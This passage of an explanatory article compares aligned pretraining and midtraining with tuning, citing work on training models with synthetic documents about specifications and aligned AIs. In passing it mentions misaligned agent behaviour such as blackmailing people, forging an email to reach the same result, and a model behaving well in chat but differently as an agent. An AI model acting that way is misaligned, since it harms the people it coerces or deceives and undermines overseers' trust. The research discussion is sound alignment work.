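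Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* attributes much of the misalignment to what the tuning left out. At the time, nearly all of Claude's alignment training was RLHF on chat conversations, with no examples of an agent using tools. That had been enough for models used mostly for chat. When Anthropic ran a scaled-down version of this training on a smaller model, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell only slightly and soon levelled off. A hypothetical model that behaves well in chat but differently as an agent would show the same pattern, since more polite conversations would teach it nothing new about how to act as an agent.

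Kutasov and colleagues study teaching a model the reasons for the behaviour developers want. A model that has learned only not to blackmail people might still forge an email to get the same result. If it had also learned why blackmail is wrong, it would have some basis for rejecting the forgery too. Minder and colleagues place this approach among methods that shape a model with synthetic text in the style of pretraining data.

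In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), working with Anthropic, describe a more specific method. After pretraining and before alignment tuning, they train a model on synthetic documents that discuss its specification, the written account of how it should behave. Two models with identical tuning can then adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents discussed. The researchers also report substantially less misaligned behaviour by agents, a more encouraging result than OpenAI's with Geodesic's documents.

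The difference may come from the content. A specification sets out what the model should value across many situations, while Geodesic's documents mostly describe what particular AIs did. OpenAI's suggested next steps include training on documents about a specification and examples of reasoning about it. OpenAI thinks companies are more likely to adopt midtraining than pretraining for alignment, because they can test midtraining with less risk.

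### Moving the work does not remove it

Li and colleagues add their documents before tuning, and they still tune the model. Every other finished assistant in these experiments was also tuned. A base model that usually picks the aligned option from a list may still respond to a request for a recipe by writing three more requests, so it needs something to turn it into an assistant.

Some of the reductions in alignment training are also smaller than they appear. Geodesic's model with documents throughout was trained on about 5.5 billion tokens of text about aligned AIs, more than the roughly 4 billion tokens of its SFT. The comments used to train Minder and colleagues' large models totaled about 2.7 billion tokens, nearly 19 times as many as their SFT data. A developer who counted only the final stages would miss most of the alignment work, which had moved to an earlier stage.

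Tuned models did much of that earlier work. Models including GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and tuned versions of Olmo 3 wrote Geodesic's documents, and Qwen3.5 wrote the comments in the assistant's voice. People had to decide what counted as aligned, in a constitution or through their choice of dilemmas. Aligned pretraining can pass these judgments on to a new base model, but people still have to make them.

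Minder and colleagues tested only SFT, and only on fairly small models, which is too little evidence for their conclusion that tuning cannot install values a model didn't learn in pretraining. Jagadeesh and colleagues report broad and lasting improvements from reinforcement learning on beneficial traits after pretraining. Their models had surely read about kindness and honesty in ordinary text, so the result doesn't refute a weak version of the claim, but it does suggest that developers don't have to prepare the character in advance.

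The results so far suggest that aligned pretraining complements tuning. It would be most useful for improving behaviour in situations the tuning data don't cover, such as the agentic tasks missing from Claude 4's alignment training. The work on specifications gives some reason to expect this improvement, but after full reasoning training, OpenAI's agents showed no clear benefit from the documents they had been trained on.
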